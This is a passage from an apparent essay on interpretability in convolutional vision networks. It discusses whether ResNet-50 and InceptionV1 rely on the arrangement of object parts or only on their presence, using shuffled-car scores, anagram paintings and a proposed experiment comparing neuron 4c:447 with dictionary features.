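| Intact car | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Shuffled car | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If the highest-scoring other class is dog, with a score of 1, the network labels the car correctly whether it is intact or shuffled, so accuracy doesn't show that the detector failed to respond to the shuffled car. If that class is bus, with a score of 5, the network labels the shuffled car a bus. Arrangement should therefore matter most when the competing classes have the same parts. This would explain why the standard ResNet-50 does fairly well on shuffled photographs from 16 broad categories but badly on anagrams, where the two animals are made of the same pieces.

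*The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) found a compatible pattern in scenes. In four convolutional networks, the early stages were more sensitive to how objects were arranged, and the later stages to which objects were present. A network can use arrangement to build its detectors and then discard much of that information.

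The similarity results for ResNet-50 limit how much this explanation can account for. If layout-sensitive detectors dominated its later layers, those layers should have responded more similarly to two wolves made of different pieces than to a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, and they did not. ResNet-50 may have such detectors, but they seem to account for a small share of its activity, at least on these paintings. InceptionV1 may differ. Its strong texture preference in the 2018 test is weak evidence either way because of the problems with that test.

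These experiments can't show whether neurons or dictionary features are the better units, because the network's output for a picture doesn't depend on how researchers describe its activations. To compare the units, researchers would have to record both while moving the parts. They could swap the windows and wheels in photographs of cars, then measure neuron 4c:447, the car features in a mixed4c dictionary and the final class score on the same pictures. Given the neuron's weights, including the negative ones where parts don't belong, its response should fall sharply even when the class score hardly changes.
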